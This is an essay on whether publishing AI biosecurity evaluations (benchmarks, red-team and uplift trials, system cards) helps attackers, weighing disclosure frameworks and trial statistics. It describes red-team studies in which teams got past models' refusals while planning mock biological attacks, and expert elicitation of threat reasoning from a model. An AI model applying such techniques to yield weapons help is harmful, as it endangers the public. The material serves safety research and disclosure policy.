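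Lewis and colleagues describe a case in biology where caution backfired. Researchers who reported a new type of bacterial toxin in 2013 withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work against it, which severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

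Bakerlee and Alexanian are cautious about most discussion of biological threats but were fairly relaxed about AI evaluations. They thought the published red-teaming they knew of in March 2024 was "fairly responsible", since it dealt with known ways of misusing biology and could lead to better security. Their list of topics that seemed safe to discuss included public methods for measuring how much models help with classic biological weapons. The exception was information about models' ability to come up with novel weapons, an ability some developers now assess and report on.

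### Would the same reasoning restrict textbooks?

A good review article also provides selection, validation, assembly and direction. Its authors pick out the important findings from hundreds of papers, other experts check the draft, and the article organizes the material and often suggests what to study next. If these features were enough to justify restricting a document, journals would have to stop publishing reviews in large parts of microbiology. Lewis and colleagues themselves say that no clear line separates biological information that is useful only for harm from information that is safe to share.

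One possible answer is that the purpose of the selection matters. A textbook writer picks what students and doctors need to know, while someone writing a threat model picks what an attacker would need. The harm from secrecy also differs. Restricting a textbook would hurt thousands of students, whereas the people who most need a full threat model could still read it through a trusted network, as the Frontier Model Forum proposes.

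This answer supports restricting only the few passages that specialists wrote with an attacker's needs in mind. Even those may have public equivalents, since anyone can buy histories of state weapons programs that also describe which obstacles mattered to people trying to build weapons. A threat model adds something only where it is more specific, accurate or current than those histories.

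## The view that the answer depends on the reader

Some researchers think that how much a publication adds depends on who reads it. A threat model can be more specific than any published history and still be useless to a government laboratory that already knows its contents or to a novice who can't understand them.

Lewis and colleagues apply this idea to biology. They point out that the same information can be hazardous if a rogue state has it and harmless if a would-be bioterrorist does, so what scientists can safely share depends on who is likely to misuse it. If the likely misusers are few and all highly sophisticated, scientists can share hazards that are easy to discover, because the misusers probably know about them already. Publicizing even an easy discovery can be risky when there are many unsophisticated misusers, since many of them would never have made it themselves.

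### Who lacks the knowledge and can use it

Shevlane and Dafoe built a general framework that combines whether attackers would have the knowledge anyway (counterfactual possession) with their ability to find, understand and apply published knowledge (absorption capacity).

Absorption capacity depends partly on the publication. Papers range from those that contain everything someone needs to cause harm to those that are useless without a large investment and a lot of additional knowledge. Most evaluation reports are close to the latter. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how easily attackers can turn defensive knowledge to their own use, for instance by studying the design of a detection system to evade it. Evaluation reports raise this problem because testers write them for people who want to prevent harm.

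More capable attackers can make better use of a publication, but they are also more likely to know what is in it. The people who gain most are therefore those who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. In the engine example, the warning about the gasket is most useful to a beginner who can take an engine apart but has never heard of the problem, while someone who has never held a spanner can't act on it.

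Publishing some kinds of knowledge helps a wider range of readers. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, publishing it helps nearly everyone else who can apply it, including some very capable groups. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Einstein case". Some evaluation results are similar, except that the barrier is access rather than skill. Even excellent government virologists can't test an unreleased model without access to it.

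Their other extreme is the "script kiddie" case, named after slang for unskilled hackers who run other people's programs. Applying this kind of knowledge takes very little skill, so publishing it helps even unskilled people. A working attack program is an example, but an ordinary system card is very far from this extreme.

### Different parts help different readers

Different parts of one publication can help actors with different abilities. An AI paper may offer a scientific insight, the code that implements it and a trained model. Shevlane and Dafoe expect a strong insight to help highly capable actors who had not quite reached it themselves. Code is more useful to less capable actors, since experts could reconstruct it from the paper. The trained model helps people who couldn't afford to train their own.

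Different parts of an evaluation release help different readers. An explanation of why a model fails at advanced biology is useful mainly to someone who knows enough biology to understand the failures. Almost anyone can use a table of scores, though only to decide which model to try. A set of expert answers might help a group that knows how to train models, while a model that evaluators had already made more dangerous would help people without that skill.

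Leaving out ready-made tools protects mainly against less capable readers, who couldn't rebuild them. That protection may not last. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that a paper published without tools often prompts further work that makes the idea easier to apply. Novices can also now ask an AI model to explain a difficult page, so they can probably understand and apply more of what they read than when Shevlane and Dafoe's framework appeared in 2020.

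### When to release information that terrorists could use

Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, asked when a government should release private information that might help terrorists. They distinguish three kinds:

- Organizational information concerns how terrorist groups operate. It helps analysts predict what a group will do, but may also show the group its own weaknesses.
- General information has ordinary uses in science or government, but people can analyze it to find unknown vulnerabilities. Data on fiber-optic networks are an example.
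- Target-specific information reveals a vulnerability that the government already knows about.

They built models of the second and third kinds. Both assume a government that wants what is best for society and terrorists who want to do as much damage as they can.

In the model of general information, the government and terrorists search the same limited set of targets, the government to protect them and the terrorists to attack them. Releasing information speeds up both searches. Over time the government fixes more weaknesses, so the terrorists eventually do better to stop searching and attack the best target they have found. Whether release helps depends mostly on which side makes better use of the information. Shapiro and Siegel think this is usually the government, because it can draw on analysts throughout society, while small underground groups can typically do almost no research. They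 cite two researchers who used public data on fingerprint readers to find a weakness in the American system for screening visitors. The researchers proposed a fix that would work even if terrorists knew exactly how the system operated.

The result for target-specific information turns on the chance that terrorists already know about the weakness. Release makes them more likely to know about it, but it usually also helps people defend the target. As a simplified version, suppose that terrorists attack any weakness they know about and that publication makes certain that they know. Let $k$ be the chance that they already know, $s$ the chance that an attack succeeds under secrecy, and $s'$ the lower chance once publication has led to better defenses. The chance of a successful attack is $ks$ under secrecy and $s'$ after publication, so publishing is safer when

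$$k > \frac{s'}{s}$$

As a hypothetical example, if publication cuts the chance of success from 50% to 30%, the government should publish when $k$ is above 60%. If publication cuts the chance to 10%, the threshold falls to 20%.

Shapiro and Siegel's full model has several targets, and defending one may lead terrorists to attack another. The model gives the same kind of rule, but each target has its own threshold, which is lower the more release improves defenses. To estimate what terrorists know, they suggest asking whether a casual observer could see the weakness, then searching the internet for it. For example, anyone can read the hazard labels on trains entering a chemical plant, so an attacker learns little from a report that the plant handles dangerous chemicals.

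Real officials also worry about blame. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials and found that 79% thought terrorists knew more about potential targets than they had in 2000. Under the model, that favors openness, but 67% said the use of secrecy labels had increased. When deciding what to release, 40% gave "a lot" of weight to political backlash. A company deciding what to put in a system card may have similar worries.

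The model is harder to apply to evaluation reports because it has one adversary and one value of $k$. A state program might already know what is in a passage while most novices don't, so the same passage could be above the threshold for one and below it for the other. The model of specific targets also has no term for the attacker's skill. This omission may be reasonable for a poorly guarded building, but it is serious for biology, where many readers of a passage couldn't use it.

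If the answer depends on the reader, publishers might try to choose their readers, as the Frontier Model Forum proposes to do with restricted tiers. Shapiro and Siegel think this works best for target-specific information, because the government knows who needs it. A flaw in a named model is similar, since the developer is the obvious recipient. Shapiro and Siegel are more doubtful about general information, because officials often don't know which outside experts could use it. Evaluators may have the same difficulty with full threat models, because the person best able to use one could be someone they have never heard of.

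### A worked example

A public report reaches everyone, so its effect is the sum of its effects on different readers. The framework's two properties give a simple formula for each reader. Suppose an actor needs both a certain piece of content and the ability to apply it. Let $h$ be the chance of having the content anyway and $a$ the chance of being able to apply it. If the two are independent, the actor's chance of success is $ha$ without the report and $a$ with it, so

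$$\text{gain} = (1-h) \times a$$

The table uses invented numbers for three kinds of reader: novices with no relevant training, mid-tier groups with some trained members and money, and state programs with laboratories and specialists.

| Reader | $h$ | $a$ | Gain per actor | Number of actors | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 1,000 | 16 |
| Mid-tier group | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 10 | 2 |
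| State program | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.019 | 5 | about 0.1 |

A mid-tier group gains more than ten times as much as a novice or a state program, which fits the Goldilocks zone. But there are so many novices that together they gain eight times as much as all the mid-tier groups. If a novice's chance of applying the content is 0.0002 instead of 0.02, the novices' total gain falls to 0.16, and the mid-tier groups together gain the most.

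That hundredfold change might come from a fairly modest disagreement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates an attacker's chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each stage. If a project has five equally hard stages, an overall chance of 0.02 means about a 46% chance at each stage, and 0.0002 means about 18%. Two experts could easily disagree by that much about a novice's chance of completing a stage.

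*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a multi-step model to compare the biological risk from many weak actors with the risk from a few powerful ones. In the model, the likely culprit is a powerful actor even though weak ones are far more numerous, but weak actors can quickly become the likelier culprits as the number of necessary steps falls. In the arithmetic above, cutting the stages from five to two raises the weaker novice's chance from 0.02% to about 3%, while a state program's rises only from 95% to 98%. A report that let readers skip stages would therefore help novices far more than one that explained a single stage.

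The formula also assumes that having the content and being able to apply it are unrelated, which is unlikely. Of the ten mid-tier groups, five already have the content and four can apply it. The total gain is 0 if all four groups that can apply the content already have it, and 4, twice the figure in the table, if none of them do. Groups that can use specialist knowledge are probably more likely to have looked for it, so the true figure is probably below 2.

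The totals also don't measure harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states may get less relative uplift from AI because they start from a high level, but that even a modest improvement could matter more when they combine it with specialists and advanced laboratories. In the first version of the example, the state programs' total would matter as much as the novices' only if a state's success did about 170 times as much harm as a novice's.

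### Quantities nobody has measured well

The example also leaves out how many of these actors would try to cause harm, which can change the ranking again. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk that an individual or very small group causes an epidemic. He estimated that, before any help from future AI, about 20% of 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology could make a virus in a laboratory, as could 1% of 20 million people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering and 0.1% of 200 million others. That gives about 30,000, 200,000 and 200,000 capable people. But he thought capable people with doctorates were 10 times as likely to try as those with bachelor's degrees and 30 times as likely as the others. Before allowing for people who would be caught, those with doctorates therefore account for the most attempts, despite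 being the smallest group.

Righetti's central estimate of the annual chance of such an epidemic was 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. Six subject experts and five people with strong forecasting records gave similar estimates, but he acknowledges that any such assessment relies heavily on subjective judgment.

Other attempts to quantify the risk have the same weakness. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies on experts to judge how much a given benchmark score raises each part of the risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* defines risk as the number of attacks multiplied by the chance of success and the harm from each success, but for biology it gives no values for the number of attacks or the harm.

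Direct experiments are scarce even for the models themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues found a "concerning lack" of research measuring how much AI raises people's ability to cause harm. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) argues that the existing results are hard to compare, and that a study has to specify which people it is about and what information they already had. $a$ and $h$ depend on roughly those two things.

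Larger trials would help, but the success rates that matter may be too low for them to detect. In the worked example, novices as a group gain more than the mid-tier groups if more than one novice in 400 can apply the content. If 100 novices tried and all failed, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. About 1,200 would have to try, and all fail, before researchers could rule out a rate above one in 400 with the usual 95% confidence.

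## How much of a report is already public, and how that can be measured

Someone can check whether a publication adds anything by listing the pieces of information in it and searching for each one in other public sources. RAND did this in 2004 for maps and other geographic data, and nobody seems to have done it on as large a scale for AI evaluation reports.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, some American agencies restricted public access to maps, aerial images and similar data because officials feared that terrorists would use them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the US Geological Survey, which both produce such data, asked RAND how attackers could exploit what was public. RAND published its findings in *Mapping the Risks* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004).

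### RAND's audit of public maps

The researchers first examined what attackers need, working through imagined attacks on infrastructure, military sites and cultural landmarks and estimating the damage each would do. An attacker first has to choose and locate a target, and public sources help a lot with that. Planning the attack takes recent, detailed information, such as a site's internal layout and current security, and very little of that is public. RAND concluded that attackers would more likely get it by watching the site, reading engineering textbooks or talking to people who know that kind of facility.

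Next, the researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programs, offices and initiatives that published geographic data. From these they picked the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive information about critical sites. A dataset could be a data file, a web page or a document. They also sampled more than 300 sources outside the federal government to see where else an attacker could look.

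They recommended that officials put each dataset through three filters in order:

- Usefulness: would the information help someone choose a target, locate it or plan an attack?
- Uniqueness: could an attacker readily get the same information from another source, or by going to look?
- Social benefits and costs: would the gain in security from restricting the information outweigh the loss to everyone else who uses it?

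Only information that passes the first two filters needs the third. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (2004), a shorter companion brief, gives examples of the harm that restricting information could do. Fishing crews need accurate nautical charts, and emergency services need to know what is on a site before they reach it.

At most 37 of the 629 datasets (fewer than 6%) looked potentially useful to an attacker, and at most six (fewer than 1%) looked both useful and unique. The researchers found none that was critical, meaning that the attack would be impossible without it. By the time they published, agencies had withdrawn the useful and unique datasets or put them behind passwords.

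They made an exception for data that reveal a little-known weakness, such as a choke point in a power grid, because those data might be hard to find elsewhere. Restricting most location data would hardly slow an attacker down.

### Limits of the audit

The percentages depend on expert judgment. Nobody had people play attackers and try to use the datasets, so a clever attacker might find uses that the researchers missed.

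The researchers chose the 629 datasets that looked most sensitive rather than sampling at random, so the share of all federal data that is useful and unique is probably well below 1%. But finding no critical dataset among the 629 doesn't prove that none exists. Even with a random sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 200.

RAND assessed each dataset separately and excluded sensitive information that someone might create by combining them. It warned that separate pieces could be more useful to an attacker when combined, which is the composition problem that Ovadya and Whittlestone describe in AI research.

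Maps also differ from evaluation reports in the kind of information they contain. A site's security arrangements go out of date, while a laboratory technique may keep working for decades. Most people can use a map, but many readers of a technical passage on virology couldn't act on it. Uniqueness is easier to judge for maps because another map either shows the same pipeline or doesn't, whereas an expert's opinion about the hardest step in a project might be partly stated in a dozen places.

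RAND couldn't conclude whether public federal data gave attackers a special benefit, only that any data that did were probably scarce. So it would be a mistake to assume that 1% of the passages in evaluation reports are useful and unique, though RAND's method is easier to apply to those reports than its numbers are.

### Four evaluation reports

The first two filters can be applied to the parts of an evaluation report that might interest a malicious actor, such as the tasks, the rubric and the scores. The four reports below are a benchmark paper, a red-team study, a human uplift study and an outside group's tests of a new model.

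Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative about real biological risk than the other two public benchmarks that developers most often report. Many questions include an image. In the harder version, the test-taker has to pick every right answer, so a guess among five statements would succeed about once in 32 tries. SecureBio's paper on the test reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields, with internet access.

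The paper describes what the test covers, how it works and how well people do on it. The full set of questions is less widely available. Anthropic notes that the major developers share the test through the Frontier Model Forum.

The full set would probably pass the uniqueness filter, since SecureBio wanted questions that people couldn't answer by searching the internet. It might also pass the usefulness filter for someone already working in a laboratory. Test designers can safely publish a benchmark made from textbook facts, but a model that does well on it may offer little that people couldn't look up. Testing unwritten know-how better measures what the model adds, but makes the benchmark riskier to publish because its contents aren't already public.

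RAND's red-team study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), tested whether the language models of summer 2023 helped people plan a biological attack. The main comparison involved 12 teams of three people, who could each spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two models. Each team wrote a plan for one of four scenarios, in which the attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction with political allies, or a private military company.

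Four experts in biology and four in security scored every plan from 1 to 9 for feasibility. The researchers combined the biology and operations scores with a geometric mean (the square root of their product) so that good logistics couldn't make up for unworkable biology. For example, one team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it a combined score of 2.37, compared with 2.88 for an ordinary average.

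The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. The difference was well within what chance could produce, and none of the plans was satisfactory. The models it tested are now so old that the study is mainly of historical interest. Anthropic described its own 2025 results as an important update to the study.

Mouton and colleagues described their method in detail, including the scoring scale, the experts' backgrounds and the average scores for each scenario. They left out the finished plans and the names of the models. They printed excerpts from four of the more troubling conversations, but rewrote the prompts to hide how the teams had got past the models' refusals.

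Mouton and colleagues also ran their own small uniqueness check. The four conversations covered the choice of agent, a laboratory procedure, ways of spreading an agent, and restrictions on drones. For each topic, the researchers pointed to similar material in public sources, such as a government health agency's website, scientific journals and popular media. This is good evidence that the topics were already public, but weaker evidence that the details were, because a web page on the same topic doesn't necessarily contain everything in the model's answer.

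The study's most surprising finding came from an extra team whose members were skilled at getting answers out of language models. The team produced the highest-scoring plan, but apparently by reading scientific papers carefully rather than by using the model. An attacker might take this as advice to look in scientific papers, but any biology student could have given the same advice.

**The Claude Opus 4 acquisition trial.** Anthropic's 2025 system card describes a planning trial with a similar design and a newer model. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times the internet-only average. All participants made critical errors. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, but it judged 2.53 close enough to that limit that it released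 Opus 4 with stronger safeguards.

A reader of the card learns what kind of person the trial was about, how long participants had, who graded the plans and how each group did. Anthropic withheld the rubric and the plans. It explains in the card that some of its thresholds and results on such weapons are sensitive, and that outside partners receive the complete assessment.

Anthropic disclosed much less about nuclear risks. It published no results from the tests that the US National Nuclear Security Administration ran on its models. The agency gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, so the company couldn't leak the details.

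The card's results also depend heavily on the choice of public baseline. Anthropic measured success against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. By that standard, a model can provide uplift even if several rival models already offer the same help. That may be a sensible way to track the total risk from AI, but it doesn't measure what the newest model adds to the others, let alone what the card adds.

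In SecureBio's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test. The score was new information because nobody outside OpenAI and its testers could have run the test before the model's release. Even afterwards, outsiders would need the questions to run it.

The table applies the filters to these four reports. The last two columns are informal judgments that no panel of specialists has checked.

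| Report and part | Disclosed | Withheld | Public sources on the same ground | Useful to an attacker? (judgment) | Unique? (judgment) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test: questions | Format, subject matter, how SecureBio designed them | Most questions and answers | Papers and manuals cover the techniques, but less of the troubleshooting | Barely, as published | Partly |
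| Virology Capabilities Test: scores | Results for experts and models | Little | None at first publication | No | Yes |
| Mouton and colleagues: scenarios | Outlines of four types of attacker | Finished plans | Histories and studies of terrorism | No | No |
| Mouton and colleagues: models' answers | Excerpts from four conversations | Original prompts, names of models | Health agency pages, journals, popular media | Slightly | Mostly not |
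| Mouton and colleagues: models' failures | Refusals, slow answers, errors that teams had to check | Full chat logs | Users' own experience of the models | Slightly in 2024, not now | Partly |
| Anthropic trial: threat model | Type of actor and general route to harm | Unclear | The company's safety policy | No | No |
| Anthropic trial: rubric | That it covers key steps in acquiring a weapon | The rubric itself | Outsiders can't check | Not as published | Not as published |
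| Anthropic trial: scores | Group averages, thresholds, the fact that everyone made critical errors | Participants' plans | None | Slightly | Yes |
| SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra: scores | Virology score, expert score, treatment of refusals | Most questions and answers | None before the model's release | Slightly | Yes |

No part of these reports is both clearly useful to a malicious actor and clearly unique. The unique parts are mostly scores, which might help someone choose a model or decide that AI is worth trying. The most useful part is probably the excerpts in RAND's study, and RAND had already found similar material elsewhere.

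This supports the skeptics, with some reservations. Another judge could reasonably rate a few of the entries differently. For example, a system card's finding that AI helped novices write much better plans might matter more than "slightly" to a hesitant group. The four reports also come from organizations that edit carefully, so they are weak evidence of what a careless one might publish. And the table can't show whether the withheld rubric would help an attacker.

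Judging each part separately also has the weakness RAND identified in its own study. Someone who reads all four reports can see models go from adding nothing measurable in 2023 to scoring almost three times as high as virologists in 2026. No single report shows the whole trend, but in this case combining them adds little, because the trend is already easy to find elsewhere. Cai's talk on SecureBio's work, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, presented a dashboard that tracks how leading models do on many biology tests.

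### Testing whether an answer is public

A search test would make the uniqueness filter less dependent on opinion. Anthropic accidentally ran a version of one when it tested Claude Opus 4 on computational biology tasks. Some of the tasks were meant to require long analysis with specialist software, but models could sometimes score very highly by searching the literature or remembering what they had learned in training. Anthropic saw this as a flaw in the test, but it is also evidence that those answers were already public, which is useful to someone deciding what to publish.

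Expert scores on the Virology Capabilities Test suggest that most of its answers aren't easy to find. Specialists with internet access got only about 22% of the questions in their own sub-fields completely right. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the experts might have found more with extra time, and one wrong statement out of several makes the whole answer wrong.

Testers could measure how much of a report is already public by giving each item in its rubric to people with ordinary search tools and recording how long they take to find it in a public source. If the rubric had 40 items, the searchers might find 30 within an hour and another eight within a day, and never find the last two. The decision to publish would then depend mostly on those two items, and perhaps on the time an attacker would save on the eight that took up to a day.

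A search like this would still make information look more available than it is, because the searchers know what they are looking for. In the engine example, someone told to look for a warning about a gasket might find one on an old forum in five minutes, but a beginner who doesn't know the gasket matters would never search for it. RAND's audit had the same weakness, since its researchers started with a federal dataset and looked for a substitute.

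Testers could measure how much this matters by giving a second group only the overall goal and asking them to list the important points themselves. If the first group found 38 of the 40 items but the second group listed only 15 of them, most of the facts would be public, but the knowledge of which ones to look for would not be. This distinction between the facts and their selection separates the skeptics' argument from the cautious view.

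Outsiders can't run either test on a rubric they haven't seen, but a developer or a government institute could run both and publish only the totals. Readers would then know how much of the withheld material was public without learning what it was.

### How much detail a safe report can give

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is a good guide to how much evaluators can disclose without publishing anything hazardous. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, how evaluators built and graded the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the comparison with people, and the interpretation of the results. A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it and none otherwise.

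Most of the 28 criteria cover details unrelated to weapons, such as the number of questions, the graders' qualifications, the exact version of the model, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the scores. By an informal count, about five involve information that might help an attacker if it were too specific: the threat model, a sample question with its answer, the instructions for human graders, the instructions for automatic graders, and the elicitation methods.

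The standard's sample texts show how informative the other criteria can be. In one, three graders mark each answer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. They disagree on 23% of the questions, discuss each disagreement for 15 minutes, and drop 7% of the answers from the analysis. In another, the developer decides before a multiple-choice test that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting ability. A higher score would only mean that more testing was needed.

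A reader could use these details to decide how far to trust the result, but they wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. Even the sample question is still informative after very large cuts. McCaslin and colleagues black out about 600 words of procedure and 450 words on containment, but leave the general form of the task, the type of laboratory and a note that the question is slightly harder than average.

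A developer loses no points for withholding a detail if an independent body vouches for it, so a report could get full marks without including anything hazardous. But full marks wouldn't prove that the report was safe to publish, because the standard assesses how clearly evaluators report, and it warns that hazards may turn up under criteria it didn't flag.

STREAM also requires the information to be in one document, even if some of it is already in another paper. Most of what the standard brings together describes how evaluators ran their tests, which should ease concerns about assembling scattered information in one place. For example, putting the number of graders next to the number of questions doesn't create a plan for an attack.

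The first version of STREAM is for benchmarks, so it doesn't fully cover red-team exercises or uplift studies, but much of it would still improve reports on them. For the Opus 4 trial, for example, Anthropic could have stated the range of possible scores, whether the graders knew which group had written each plan, and how often the graders agreed. Mouton and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that a study of attack planning can report this kind of detail while keeping the plans private.

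### Why a direct trial would be hard

A randomized trial would be the most direct way to measure what a report adds. Every participant would have the internet and an AI model, and half would also get the report. Researchers would then compare how many in each group completed a task.

The difficulty is that few people succeed at hard laboratory work, and a report would probably change that number only slightly. Let $p_1$ be the success rate without the report and $p_2$ the rate with it. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

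$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, which limits how often a trial finds an effect when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance that the trial detects a real effect of the assumed size.

Active Site's laboratory trial suggests that about 6% is a realistic success rate for novices. If a report doubled that rate to 12%, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to detect the difference. They would need about 1,200 in each group to detect a rise to 9%, and about 25,700 to detect a rise to 6.6%.

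Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people a trial needs, because the sample size formula divides by the square of the difference in success rates. Trials still have to be large when the task is easier. In the engine example, the report raised the success rate from 50% to 52%, and a trial would need about 9,800 people in each group to detect that.

A small trial that found no effect would therefore prove very little. With 350 people in each group, researchers could be fairly confident that a report didn't double the success rate, but they would almost certainly miss an increase of a tenth. That increase could matter if thousands of people who wanted to do harm read the report.

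Researchers could use fewer participants if they scored each person's work instead of recording only success or failure. If participants write plans, as in the Opus 4 trial, and their scores have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, about 106 people in each group would be enough to detect an average gain of 5 points, and about 660 for a gain of 2 points. But people who write better plans aren't necessarily more likely to succeed in a laboratory.

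Differences between participants can also hide a small effect. Three teams in RAND's 2024 study had the same scenario and the same model, yet they scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. The top team's plan went through a shorter review, which probably raised its score and may explain part of the gap. Even so, the gap is far larger than the average difference of 0.22 between teams with and without a model.

Mouton and colleagues estimated that they would need ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22 points. Their published statistics imply that they would need about 33 times as many, or nearly 400 teams of three, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. This is because the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, was about 0.45 points.

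In a trial of a published report, the comparison group could find the report online. Researchers could block the page, but news articles and blog posts might repeat its contents, and newer AI models might have learned them in training. Researchers could avoid this problem by running the trial before the report is released.

The hardest problem is choosing the task, because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon and have to use a harmless substitute. A report about weapons might not help with the substitute even if it would help someone make a weapon. Researchers would have to write a matching report about the harmless task, with its own threat model, rubric and list of failures, and the result would depend on how closely that report resembled a real one.

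## Whether the models already supply what a report contains

AI models are a large part of the public baseline, and they have changed faster than any library or website. A model can pick a few relevant papers out of thousands, combine them and explain the result at the reader's level. Cautious people worry that evaluation reports do much the same, so a report can add less as models get better at this.

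*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* similarly counts a model as providing uplift if it reduces the time, skill or judgment a non-expert needs to turn dispersed information into a coherent plan, even if all of the information is public. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

Unlike a report, a model can also answer follow-up questions. Models clearly supply assembly and much of the selection, but they are much less reliable at validation. The main evidence on whether they supply direction is one small experiment from 2024.

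### Trials with written tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on hard problems from eight sets of tasks. Ten of them, with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, sometimes with only the internet and sometimes with several leading models of mid-2025 as well. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one long computer task under one of these two conditions. The longest task allowed 13 hours.

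People with models answered just over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for people without them, or roughly 3.4 times as many. The odds ratio was 4.16 (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), which makes the effect sound somewhat larger than it was. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts without models scored 22.2%. But the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question, and the experts had 15 to 30.

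Models made no measurable difference on one set of tasks, a long virology design exercise. People with only the internet scored 58% and people with models scored 53%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed the need to search the literature. If so, much of the models' help on the other tasks was in picking out the relevant papers. A report that named the right paper might then be a fair substitute for a model, but it would add little for someone who already had a model. The evidence is weak, since only about 15 people did the exercise, the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and no group worked without the paper.

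Novices also got less from the models than the models could provide. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25%, while a model working alone scored 49%. The novices could have done better just by copying the model's answers, and nobody needs the elicitation advice in evaluation reports to do that. Seeing a table of scores might persuade them to try it, though, because it shows where models do better than experts.

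For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a trial in 2026 with more skilled participants. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure already in the scientific literature. Graders marked each protocol out of 96 points and looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

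Twelve of the biologists used a version of the model without safeguards, and six had only the internet. On the card's chart, the protocols earned about 0.64 of the available points with the model and 0.37 without it. Even so, the protocols written with the model averaged 4.3 critical failures. Anthropic had decided to consider an average below 1.8 notable. The best protocol had two critical failures, and nobody produced a complete one.

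This trial is good evidence about what a report could still add. The procedure was public and the model could search the web, but people with doctorates who were given 16 hours still made about four mistakes that would ruin the work. A list of the 18 critical failures would therefore probably help a trained reader who already had the literature and the model. Anthropic published the number of failures but not the list.

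Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to red-team the model and rate it from 0 to 4. A 0 meant it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, and a 4 meant it offered insights few experts could provide. The median rating was 2, which meant it offered specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave a 4. The experts consistently praised the model for compressing weeks of reading across several fields into one session.

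A later model, Claude Mythos 5, seems to have come closer to replacing specialists. Anthropic's June 2026 system card describes an exercise in which six teams, each made up of a biologist and someone skilled at using models, designed a defense against a hypothetical crop disease. Three teams had specialists in plant disease and three had generalists. Two of the generalist teams did better than all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work, which took each team 16 hours, would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

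In a separate trial with the same model, five teams wrote plans for a biological attack, and all five chose the same broad class of agent. They would presumably have learned nothing new from a report that named that class. But every plan had critical gaps, so the teams were better at choosing an approach than at working out the details.

Anthropic's trials are small, and MCNAIR has encouraged the company to run larger ones. The existing trials also involve models that Anthropic has since replaced, so they may understate what an attacker can now get from a model.

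### Esvelt's experiment with mirror bacteria

In December 2024, a group of scientists published a 299-page report on mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical cells whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life. They warned that creating and releasing such bacteria could be catastrophic. Shortly before the report came out, one of its authors tested whether other biologists could foresee the danger with a model's help. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) describes the test.

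Esvelt recruited twelve people with graduate training in biology who didn't know about the unpublished report. Ten used Claude Sonnet 3.5 and web search, and two used web search alone. They had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released a mirror-image version of a common bacterium, and to explain what would help or hinder its growth. Esvelt based the grading rubric on the report and used copies of Claude to grade the answers.

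The biologists with the model averaged 28.5 out of 100 and the two without it averaged 43.5, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A 2010 magazine article about mirror-image microbes scored 36 on the same rubric. The model often misled the biologists by telling them the bacteria would be unable to find food, and most of them seem to have believed it.

Esvelt then questioned the model himself, trying not to reveal anything that would earn marks. He kept asking it for examples and extrapolations, and asked it to reconsider its answers whether or not they were correct. After 15 minutes, the model's summary of the conversation scored 80. He tried the same approach with Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, but it kept answering that mirror bacteria couldn't survive anywhere, and scored 5.

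Esvelt suggests that models go through four stages in their ability to reveal a new threat:

1. The model can't reason about the threat, even with guidance from an expert who knows about it.
2. It can reason about the threat with that expert's guidance.
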